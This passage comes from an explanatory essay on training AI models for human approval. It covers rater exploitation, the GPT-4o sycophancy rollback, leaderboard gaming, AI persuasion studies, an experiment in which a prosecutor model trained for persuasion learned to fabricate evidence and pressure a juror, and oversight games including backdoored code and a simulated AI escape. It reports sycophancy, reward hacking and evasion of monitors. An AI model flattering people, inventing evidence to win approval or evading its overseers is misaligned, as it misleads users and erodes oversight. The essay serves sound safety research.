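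Raters' identities don't have to be perfectly hidden, though. Suppose exploitable raters approve a harmful answer 90% of the time and a sound one 50% of the time, while other raters approve the harmful answer 10% of the time and the sound one 70%. The harmful answer earns the policy more approval only if the chance that the rater is exploitable is above 60%. If 2% of raters are exploitable, reaching that threshold requires a clue about 74 times as common among them as among other raters. If 20% are exploitable, the clue has to be only 6 times as common.

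Clues also add up over a conversation. If 2% of raters are exploitable, two independent clues that are each 9 times as common among them would be enough. Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, would remove most of these clues.

### Where raters disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries what they wanted from language models, then had them talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to share their values, which they rated 54 on average.

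Participants also disagreed about which models were best. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Among US participants, the most popular model was a person's first choice at most 45% of the time when it was shown with three others. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone, groups of 10 made poor choices more often than groups of 100.

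A varied pool of raters can't express its preferences if all the answers on offer are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that standard ways of collecting comparisons fail to teach models some preferences. The dataset it introduced, Community Alignment, therefore uses answers that were deliberately generated to differ from each other.

Some disagreement between raters is only about how to use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated how generous each of 1,394 PRISM raters was and how much of the scale they used. This reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%, but it didn't improve predictions of which answer they would prefer. A policy can't exploit a rater's overall generosity, because it raises the scores of good and bad answers alike. Age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency explained almost none of these differences,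 so a demographically balanced pool won't necessarily include raters who use the scale differently.

People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

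Pooling would cancel these inconsistencies if they were random, but in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the gap in scores, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters could just favor strict ones.

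Another option is to give some raters' labels less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 people who rated answers for the MultiPref dataset. With these estimates, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, but this doesn't show that the model exploited raters less. Without known answers, such a method has to judge raters partly by how well their labels agree with everyone else's, so it may discount the one person who noticed an error.

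### Whether raters share the errors that matter

Raters' disagreements about values are weak evidence of whether they miss the same mistakes. Nearly all PRISM participants want factual answers, but people who want this can still believe the same invented quotation.

Wen and colleagues' reading experiment gives some evidence that exploits learned from one group of raters also work on another. In one setup, the raters were in effect completely replaced, because the training signal came from Chatbot Arena's voters and freelancers judged the policy's answers. The freelancers still accepted far more of its wrong answers after training than before.

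Model judges share weaknesses too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against one set of judges learned adversarial outputs that also succeeded on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. The paper concludes that even judges as strong as GPT-4.1 are vulnerable.

Raters might also share errors because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain could lead raters to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of judgments come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring such an answer by δ, then

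average preference = p₀ + f × δ,

where p₀ is the preference without strain.

In one illustration, strain affects 20% of judgments and shifts them 15 percentage points toward the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. As with sycophancy, training can magnify this lead. At β = 10, it would raise comforting answers from 20% of the policy's outputs to 45%.

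Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would be equivalent to only about 48 independent ones if ratings within each group had a correlation of 0.1. Nobody has measured that correlation for preference raters, so the figure is only an illustration.

The whole proposal is a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings. A company could look for signs of this in its own records by checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session and as they see more distressing material, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. If the hypothesis is right, rotating people within one overworked team would do little, while shorter shifts or a second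 team under better conditions might help.

### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to testing these safeguards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assigns each comparison to a random rater, but only as a theoretical assumption. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, picks a model judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one prompt. But the underlying judge can stay the same, so its blind spots can remain.

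The nearest evidence on the median comes from reward models. On a helpfulness task, one of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles scored 2.65 with the mean and 2.61 with the median. This small difference is weak evidence about human raters, who may also change their ratings in response to the aggregation rule. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) shows in theory that if raters want their own rating to be the median, they all end up reporting the same value instead of their honest views. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median-based method avoids much of this problem, but they don't test whether a policy would exploit the raters less.

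A direct experiment would use questions with known answers and give the policy the evidence it needs to find them. It would train four policies that differ only in who rates their outputs:

1. The same five people rate everything.
2. The developer picks a rater at random from a pool of 40 and hides the choice from the policy.
3. The developer uses the same pool but tells the policy who will rate each answer.
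4. A new group of ten replaces the previous one after each of four rounds.

Each policy should receive the same number of ratings, and the researchers should compare the policies at similar distances from the base policy. To compare the mean with the median, they could collect three ratings per answer on a numerical scale, then train one policy on the mean ratings and another on the median ratings.

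The final test needs new raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who trained it, because training encourages the model to exploit quirks of the labeling process. Familiar raters, whose judgments trained the model, and new raters would judge the same answers. If false approval rises more among familiar raters, the difference shows how far the model has adapted to them in particular. A rise among new raters would point to errors both groups share, which rotation among similar people can't remove. The researchers should track both groups throughout training, as Yang and colleagues did with two model judges, because one group may be stricter than the other.

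If both groups judged 400 wrong and 400 right answers from each of the four policies, the test would take about 320 hours at three minutes per judgment. Collecting 5,000 training ratings for each policy would take another 1,000 hours.

A smaller study could first show whether this is worth the effort. Twenty people could each judge the same 200 wrong answers, which would take 200 hours in total. Rotation might help a great deal if different people fall for different answers, but it will help little if nearly everyone falls for some answers and almost nobody falls for the rest. The answers should come from a policy already trained for approval, because that training favors the errors most raters miss.

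## What happened in deployed systems that optimized for approval

Companies have already optimized AI models for the approval of millions of people. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training and withdrew the update within days because the model had become so sycophantic. On the best-known public leaderboard, one model fell 12 places when votes were corrected for length and formatting. These cases involve real raters and strong optimization, but several things usually changed at once, so they are better evidence that optimizing for approval can go wrong than of which safeguard would have helped.

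### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them into one update. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April 25 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

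Users soon found GPT‑4o flattering. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), suggests that the changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

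An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, users rate the flattering answer 0.4 points higher, and the base policy flatters 20% of the time. At an optimization pressure of β = 10, training on the main signal alone cuts flattery to about 3%. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the reward, flattery falls only to 10%. If they make up half, it rises to 40%, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer 0.2 points higher.

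Neither account gives the real weights. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining the update without the thumbs signal and comparing how sycophantic the two versions are.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just rewarded the model in training for earning thumbs-up ratings.

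The more independent check came from experienced staff who talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The episode is a good argument for listening to people who aren't the usual raters, but we don't know how often such testers feel uneasy about a harmless update.

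The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term user satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal advice that people come to regret, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied.

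### Users and paid annotators

Paid annotators usually work from instructions and often judge answers to someone else's question. A user who clicks thumbs-up has no instructions, has a stake in the answer and may be reacting to the whole conversation. Users also choose when to click, so the ratings may overrepresent people with strong reactions.

Users have an advantage as raters when an answer fails visibly. Someone who runs a program knows whether it worked, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' ratings are less trustworthy for advice on whether to leave a job or confront a relative, because they may enjoy being agreed with long before they see the consequences.

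The evidence that users favor agreement more than annotators do is limited. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, but gives no figures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of Chatbot Arena's voters with recruited raters also suggests this, but the two groups saw different prompts and answers, which could explain some of the difference.

These differences change how each safeguard works. A company with millions of ratings can predict users' approval very accurately, which narrows the prediction gap but not the approval gap. Limiting optimization pressure therefore means capping the weight of user ratings as well as the policy's distance from its starting point. The cap on user ratings should also apply to launch decisions, because choosing each new version by users' reactions selects for approval again.

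When the raters are users, a developer can hardly restrict what they see, because they came to read the answer. It can instead discard ratings from the kinds of conversation where approval is least reliable. It can also keep users' personal details out of the policy's input during training, so that the policy has less information about its rater.

Few users would fill in a rubric after every answer. A developer could instead ask them one narrow question, such as whether the code ran, or use a model to check the same conversations for specific faults.

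Pooling ratings is difficult because each conversation normally has only one rater, the user, who has a stake in the answer. With users' permission, a developer could ask annotators to rate a sample of the same answers and measure how much their ratings differ from the users'. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a setup that would allow a similar comparison for videos, in which several people can vote on the same pair and one category counts only votes from the person who wrote the prompt. The result might not carry over to text, though, because videos offer less opportunity for flattery than text answers do.

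The same changelog suggests that earlier replies affect later ratings. In March 2026, the leaderboard began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Users may like consistency, or a related model may continue the conversation better.

### Correcting votes for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, converts visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers into scores. It uses the same kind of formula as reward models, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. Developers advertise their models' scores, so voters act as raters even when nobody trains directly on their votes.

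LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction for style. It adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)).

The statistical model estimates γ, the effect of style, and each model's strength together from the votes. For length, the style difference is based on (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). The difference between responses of 20 and 40 tokens therefore counts about 17 times as much as the difference between responses of 500 and 520 tokens. The correction treats headers, bold text and lists similarly.

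| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, the top model stayed first, but three models that had tied for sixth moved to 4th, 11th and 18th. Length had the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with at most 0.031 for each kind of formatting. If LMSYS scaled the differences by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models.

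LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so the correction can penalize answers that are longer because they explain more. The analysis also can't show whether a developer trained a model to write long answers to win votes.

By April 2025, the leaderboard's operators had noticed that models were becoming more emotionally expressive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the leaderboard's correction. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in about 64% of comparisons, but this figure doesn't account for which models wrote them. In the full correction, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and the number of emojis had almost none. Even so, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

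A correction covers only features someone has thought to measure, and its effects can differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the style correction by default to answers based on web searches, because style affected votes on those answers differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard based on votes, which also corrects for loading time.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

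The experimental Maverick had entered the leaderboard in second place, with a score of 1417. After reporting the rank, the software developer Simon Willison realized that Meta had released a different model for download (*Initial impressions of Llama 4*, 2025). Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

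The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. When the operators tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the news site AINews.

This is a rare case in which the same public rated two closely related models, and it strongly suggests that tuning for conversation can win many votes. But Meta didn't publish a version that differed only in style, and we can't tell from the votes whether the experimental model's answers were less accurate, so some of its extra approval may have been deserved.

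### Private testing as best-of-n

A developer can also gain votes by testing many versions and releasing only the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4's release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with both companies.

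Choosing among model variants by public vote is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of outputs, with the voters as raters. Picking one of 27 variants applies less than 5 bits of selection, which is little compared with reinforcement learning, but it comes on top of any training each variant has already had.

The winning variant can lead by luck or because voters actually prefer it. Suppose voters like all 27 variants equally, but each score has a standard error of 10 points because the number of votes is limited. The best score will be about 20 points above the average by luck, and that lead will disappear in new votes. If the variants instead differ in true approval, with a standard deviation of 15 points, picking the best gains about 30 points, and the gain will persist in new votes from the same public.

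Singh and colleagues' simulation leaves the size of the benefit unclear. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive.

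Arena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points above their average. Arena has therefore answered the criticism that private testing rewards lucky scores, but not the criticism that it rewards whatever voters like.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, a gap well within the margin of error, though four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Their error ranges overlap slightly, but if these are 95% intervals, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error and probably reflects a real difference in approval. The researchers presented the extremes of the scores they observed, which weakens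 this evidence somewhat.

The operators defended selecting models for real approval, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. They are right to the extent that voters recognize good answers, but the experimental Maverick shows why a developer would want a check besides votes.

Access to the leaderboard's data may matter more than picking the best-scoring variant. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result may not apply to Arena's human voters.

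Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model that voters tested anonymously later becomes public, its score stays preliminary until it receives enough new votes. The new votes remove only the part of a model's lead that came from chance.

Arena has also begun to use more specific measures. Since June 2026, it has ranked agents partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In October it added an index of faults such as taking unauthorized actions and falsely reporting that a task is complete. Some measures were poorly designed at first. One gave models credit for fixing a mistake after a user's correction but none for avoiding the mistake, so a careless model had more chances to score. In September,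 Arena changed that measure to count every reply it could judge.

### What laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI's clearest change in training came with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, which amounts to a rubric with one criterion.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. If the reward and the test scores came from the same grader, or from graders with the same blind spots, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that those graders recognize.

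User approval kept a role in GPT-5. Its router, which decides which model answers a request, learned continuously from users' preferences, when they switched models, and measured correctness. A router has far less freedom than a policy that writes its own answers, but it can still learn to send people to the model that pleases them.

Reducing sycophancy can also lower user approval. The annotation company Surge AI describes a backlash when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, in which some users found the new model stiff and robotic. Those complaints came from a vocal group and concerned the model's whole personality, so we can't infer from them how many people missed the flattery.

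Later releases had mixed results on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Improvements can partly disappear in the next release, so developers need to repeat these tests with every update.

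Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A test that only counted flattery would not have detected this increase. The comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't establish that reducing sycophancy caused the increase.

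The laboratories have been more open about such results than about how they weight or pool people's ratings. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning, but its seven points cover neither sycophancy nor the influence of user feedback. Without knowing how ratings are weighted, outsiders can't tell whether a model became less sycophantic because its training relied less on users' approval or because it added a penalty strong enough to offset that approval. The difference matters because a penalty for flattery doesn't stop the model from gaining approval in other ways.

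## Whether the safeguards hold against more persuasive models

Leading AI models already change people's political opinions more than champion debaters do, and rewarding a model for persuasion makes it invent more evidence. A few safeguards, such as a program that checks quotations against their source, work equally well however persuasive the model is. Most others weaken as models become more persuasive, so how long they last depends on whether raters, with help from AI, can improve as fast as the models they judge.

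### Whether fixing raters' flaws is enough

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, made the pessimistic case in an online exchange with Christiano about reward engineering, which means turning what people want into a reward that a model can train on. Dai argued that if the overseer's way of evaluating outputs has a security hole, reinforcement learning with enough computing power will eventually find an output that exploits it. Dai suspected that early experiments had avoided this mainly because they used little computing power. If so, fixing known flaws only means that training takes longer to find the next one.

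As in the bridge example, the model doesn't have to want to fool anyone. It might be reasoning about something unrelated to its overseer and still write something that triggers a flaw in the overseer's judgment. Searching its reasoning for a plan to deceive would then find nothing, because the training process found the flaw by rewarding outputs that happened to trigger it.

Christiano suggested keeping the policy close to one that imitates people, for instance with a quantilizer. He thought this would be tricky but might help. But he thought developers would have to fix the flaws anyway, because searching for the highest-scoring action is so useful that a system that can't do it safely won't be competitive. He mostly hoped to solve the problem through security amplification, the plan to split questions until no overseer sees a whole attack.

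He also wants the overseer to know everything the model knows about whether an action is good. If the overseer played safe by rejecting whatever it didn't understand, the model it trained would never take actions that work for reasons that are very hard to discover.

The optimistic argument is that an overseer with enough help can stay ahead of the model it checks. Training usually changes a model gradually, so an earlier version that developers already trust could check the current one, given more time or many copies of itself. The overseer only has to notice when it can't vouch for an output and withhold approval, even if it can't tell what is wrong. Dai objected that ruling out one class of attacks helps little if others remain, and that future training methods might not change models gradually.

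Even very capable overseers might remain exploitable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that superintelligent systems can't be made robust to attack. It also rates various alignment plans on whether the main system could exploit its AI helpers and would have a reason to, and finds at least some risk in every plan. The ratings are subjective, so they are more useful for identifying where the risks are than for estimating how large they are.

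Settling this dispute requires evidence as well as argument, because the answer depends partly on how persuasive models are and partly on whether checking improves as quickly as models' ability to mislead. Researchers have started to measure both.

### How persuasive models are now

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

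The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 percentage points. An August 2024 version of about the same size shifted them by 8.6. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points, so how developers trained a model afterwards could matter more than its scale. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

One experiment amounts to training against a rater. The researchers fitted a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. They then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o.

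Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This instruction worked better than telling them to use storytelling or moral appeals, and made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Under it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. At a minute per claim, checking them would take nearly three times as long as the average conversation.

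Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. A dense set of claims looks like careful work, as the invented quotation did in the bridge example, and a hurried reader can't easily tell which claims are false.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which involved several of the same researchers, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each persuader moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

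| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to debaters' length and speed | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 points |

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because they changed length and speed together, the separate effect of each is unknown. In a later study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

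These studies measure changes of opinion, which can happen for good reasons. Most of the issues also have no established correct answer, so the results can't be converted into false approval rates. But they show that a person judging a model's arguments now often faces a better persuader than any human they are likely to have met.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a smaller study, had people ask chatbots for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive to steer them. Participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages count movement in either direction and include chatbots that weren't manipulative, so they don't show how much the hidden incentive changed people's beliefs.

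Raters can also become harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave people some protection. But in training, a warning helps only if it increases rejections of wrong answers more than rejections of right ones. An experiment with a skeptical simulated juror suggests that general suspicion could also change what the policy learns.

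### What models learn when persuasion earns the reward

That experiment comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, who trained small models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. The prosecutor argued for three rounds before a larger model acting as the juror, and its reward was essentially

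reward = juror's final probability of convicting − juror's initial probability of convicting.

Training made the prosecutor more deceptive, although nobody had told it to deceive. One model invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps against a juror who started at only 10%. It also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Persuasion improved too, with one model raising the juror's probability by 86 points after training, compared with 37 before.

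The change seems to have happened partly because the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. In 8,800 transcripts, fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most closely associated with a large change in the juror's belief, after accounting for how strong each case was. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes, so honest persuasion could work too.

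The trained model also fabricated evidence more often when the juror was more skeptical. It did so in 73% of cases when the juror started at 50%, and in nearly all cases when the juror started at 10%. Making raters harder to convince may therefore push a policy toward stronger exploits, which is close to what the pessimists expect. Raters need to get better at telling true claims from false ones, and demanding more of every claim doesn't make them better at that.

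The models also became worse at recognizing their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated claims along with the evidence and asked whether each claim was true. The models accepted the same false claims more often as training progressed, especially when asked in the middle of their own argument. So some of the fabrication probably wasn't deliberate, which supports Dai's point that training can exploit a flaw without the model intending it.

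Wei and colleagues then compared safeguards:

- **Instructions and examples.** Explaining which tactics were unacceptable, and first training the model on honest arguments, reduced dishonest tactics at the start. The effect faded as training for persuasion continued, and the model sometimes used tactics that its own reasoning had identified as forbidden.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of dishonest tactic cut the number of types used per case by 55 to 57%. Starting from a model trained on honest arguments by GPT-5.4-mini raised the reduction to between 60 and 72%.
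- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** The models learned to recognize invented claims almost perfectly, but they used dishonest tactics about as often as before.

The penalties worked best, though they made the arguments somewhat less persuasive and reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced falsehood. Falsehood may have fallen less partly because the penalty counted each type of tactic only once per case. A first invented claim had to raise the juror's probability by more than 30 points to outweigh the penalty, but further invented claims added no penalty. Penalizing each false claim might work better.

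The same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and graded the final results, so part of the measured improvement could come from dishonesty that this model fails to notice. A separate judge, or people with the evidence list, could check for this. The study also involved no human jurors, so its numbers measure what this kind of reward encourages but not how often people would believe the inventions.

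### Whether checking keeps up

In theory, a perfectly careful rater has some protection against a persuader of any skill. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what evidence to reveal and a receiver, who knows how the sender chooses, draws the right conclusions from it. Individual pieces of evidence can raise or lower the receiver's belief, but averaged over everything the sender might reveal, that belief must equal the receiver's initial belief.

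Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a rater approves any answer that seems at least 50% likely to be right. The model can show supporting evidence for every right answer and equally convincing evidence for three in seven of the wrong ones. The rater correctly concludes that each answer with such evidence has an even chance of being right, and approves them all. These make up 60% of the model's answers, and half of them are wrong. No model, however persuasive, could get this rater to approve a larger share. If the rater instead requires a 90% chance of being right, the model can win approval for at most a third of its answers, and only about 3% of all answers are wrong but approved.

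Here, unlike in the Old Bailey experiment, it helps to demand more, because the rater knows exactly how the model chooses its evidence. Real raters don't know this. When Cheng and You trained a model with 3 billion parameters to persuade other models, it became about as persuasive as much larger models.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when an overseer and its opponent differ in ability. They had language models play four games in which the overseer tries to catch or see through the opponent. In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for hidden malicious behavior in a program. In Wargames, a third model narrates a story in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

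Each model got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. These ratings work like Chatbot Arena's scores, so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers plotted these ratings against each model's Chatbot Arena score, a rough measure of its general ability.

In three of the four games, greater ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. In Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters gained no advantage, and in Mafia, detection improved faster than deception. These results are encouraging evidence that checking can be easier than misleading. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponent more, but mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

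These results help only if overseers improve along with the models they oversee. Human raters don't become much more capable from year to year, so a growing gap in ability can outweigh an overseer's natural advantage. Engels and colleagues therefore considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

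For example, suppose ability helps both sides equally, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, checking in one step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, but with four equal steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so adding steps doesn't help when the game favors the opponent.

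Using the ratings they had measured, and choosing the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less reassuring than it looks. Larger gaps lowered the success rate further.

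These percentages are projections from fitted curves, since the researchers never ran a chain of overseers. They assumed the steps were independent and instructed models to deceive, whereas a policy trained for approval would have practiced against its overseer. Winning a simulated escape is also a very different task from getting a wrong answer past a rater. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that the design of the task can determine whether greater ability helps the deceiver or the overseer.

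### AI critics and their false alarms

A developer can make a rater more capable by adding an AI critic, a model that points out possible errors. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike argues that buying better human labels will eventually stop working, because developers will run out of people who can provide them. For such cases, one approach he favors is to add a flaw to a model's answer and see whether an evaluator notices. The developer doesn't need to know how good the original was, because the altered version should nearly always be worse.

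The same test could measure how much a critic helps. Raters would judge original and altered answers with and without the critic. But a critic could catch planted flaws and still miss the ones a policy has learned to hide.

Critics also raise false alarms, and these become a larger share of the warnings as models improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so 69% of its warnings are false. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong answers and 196 right ones, so 92% are false.

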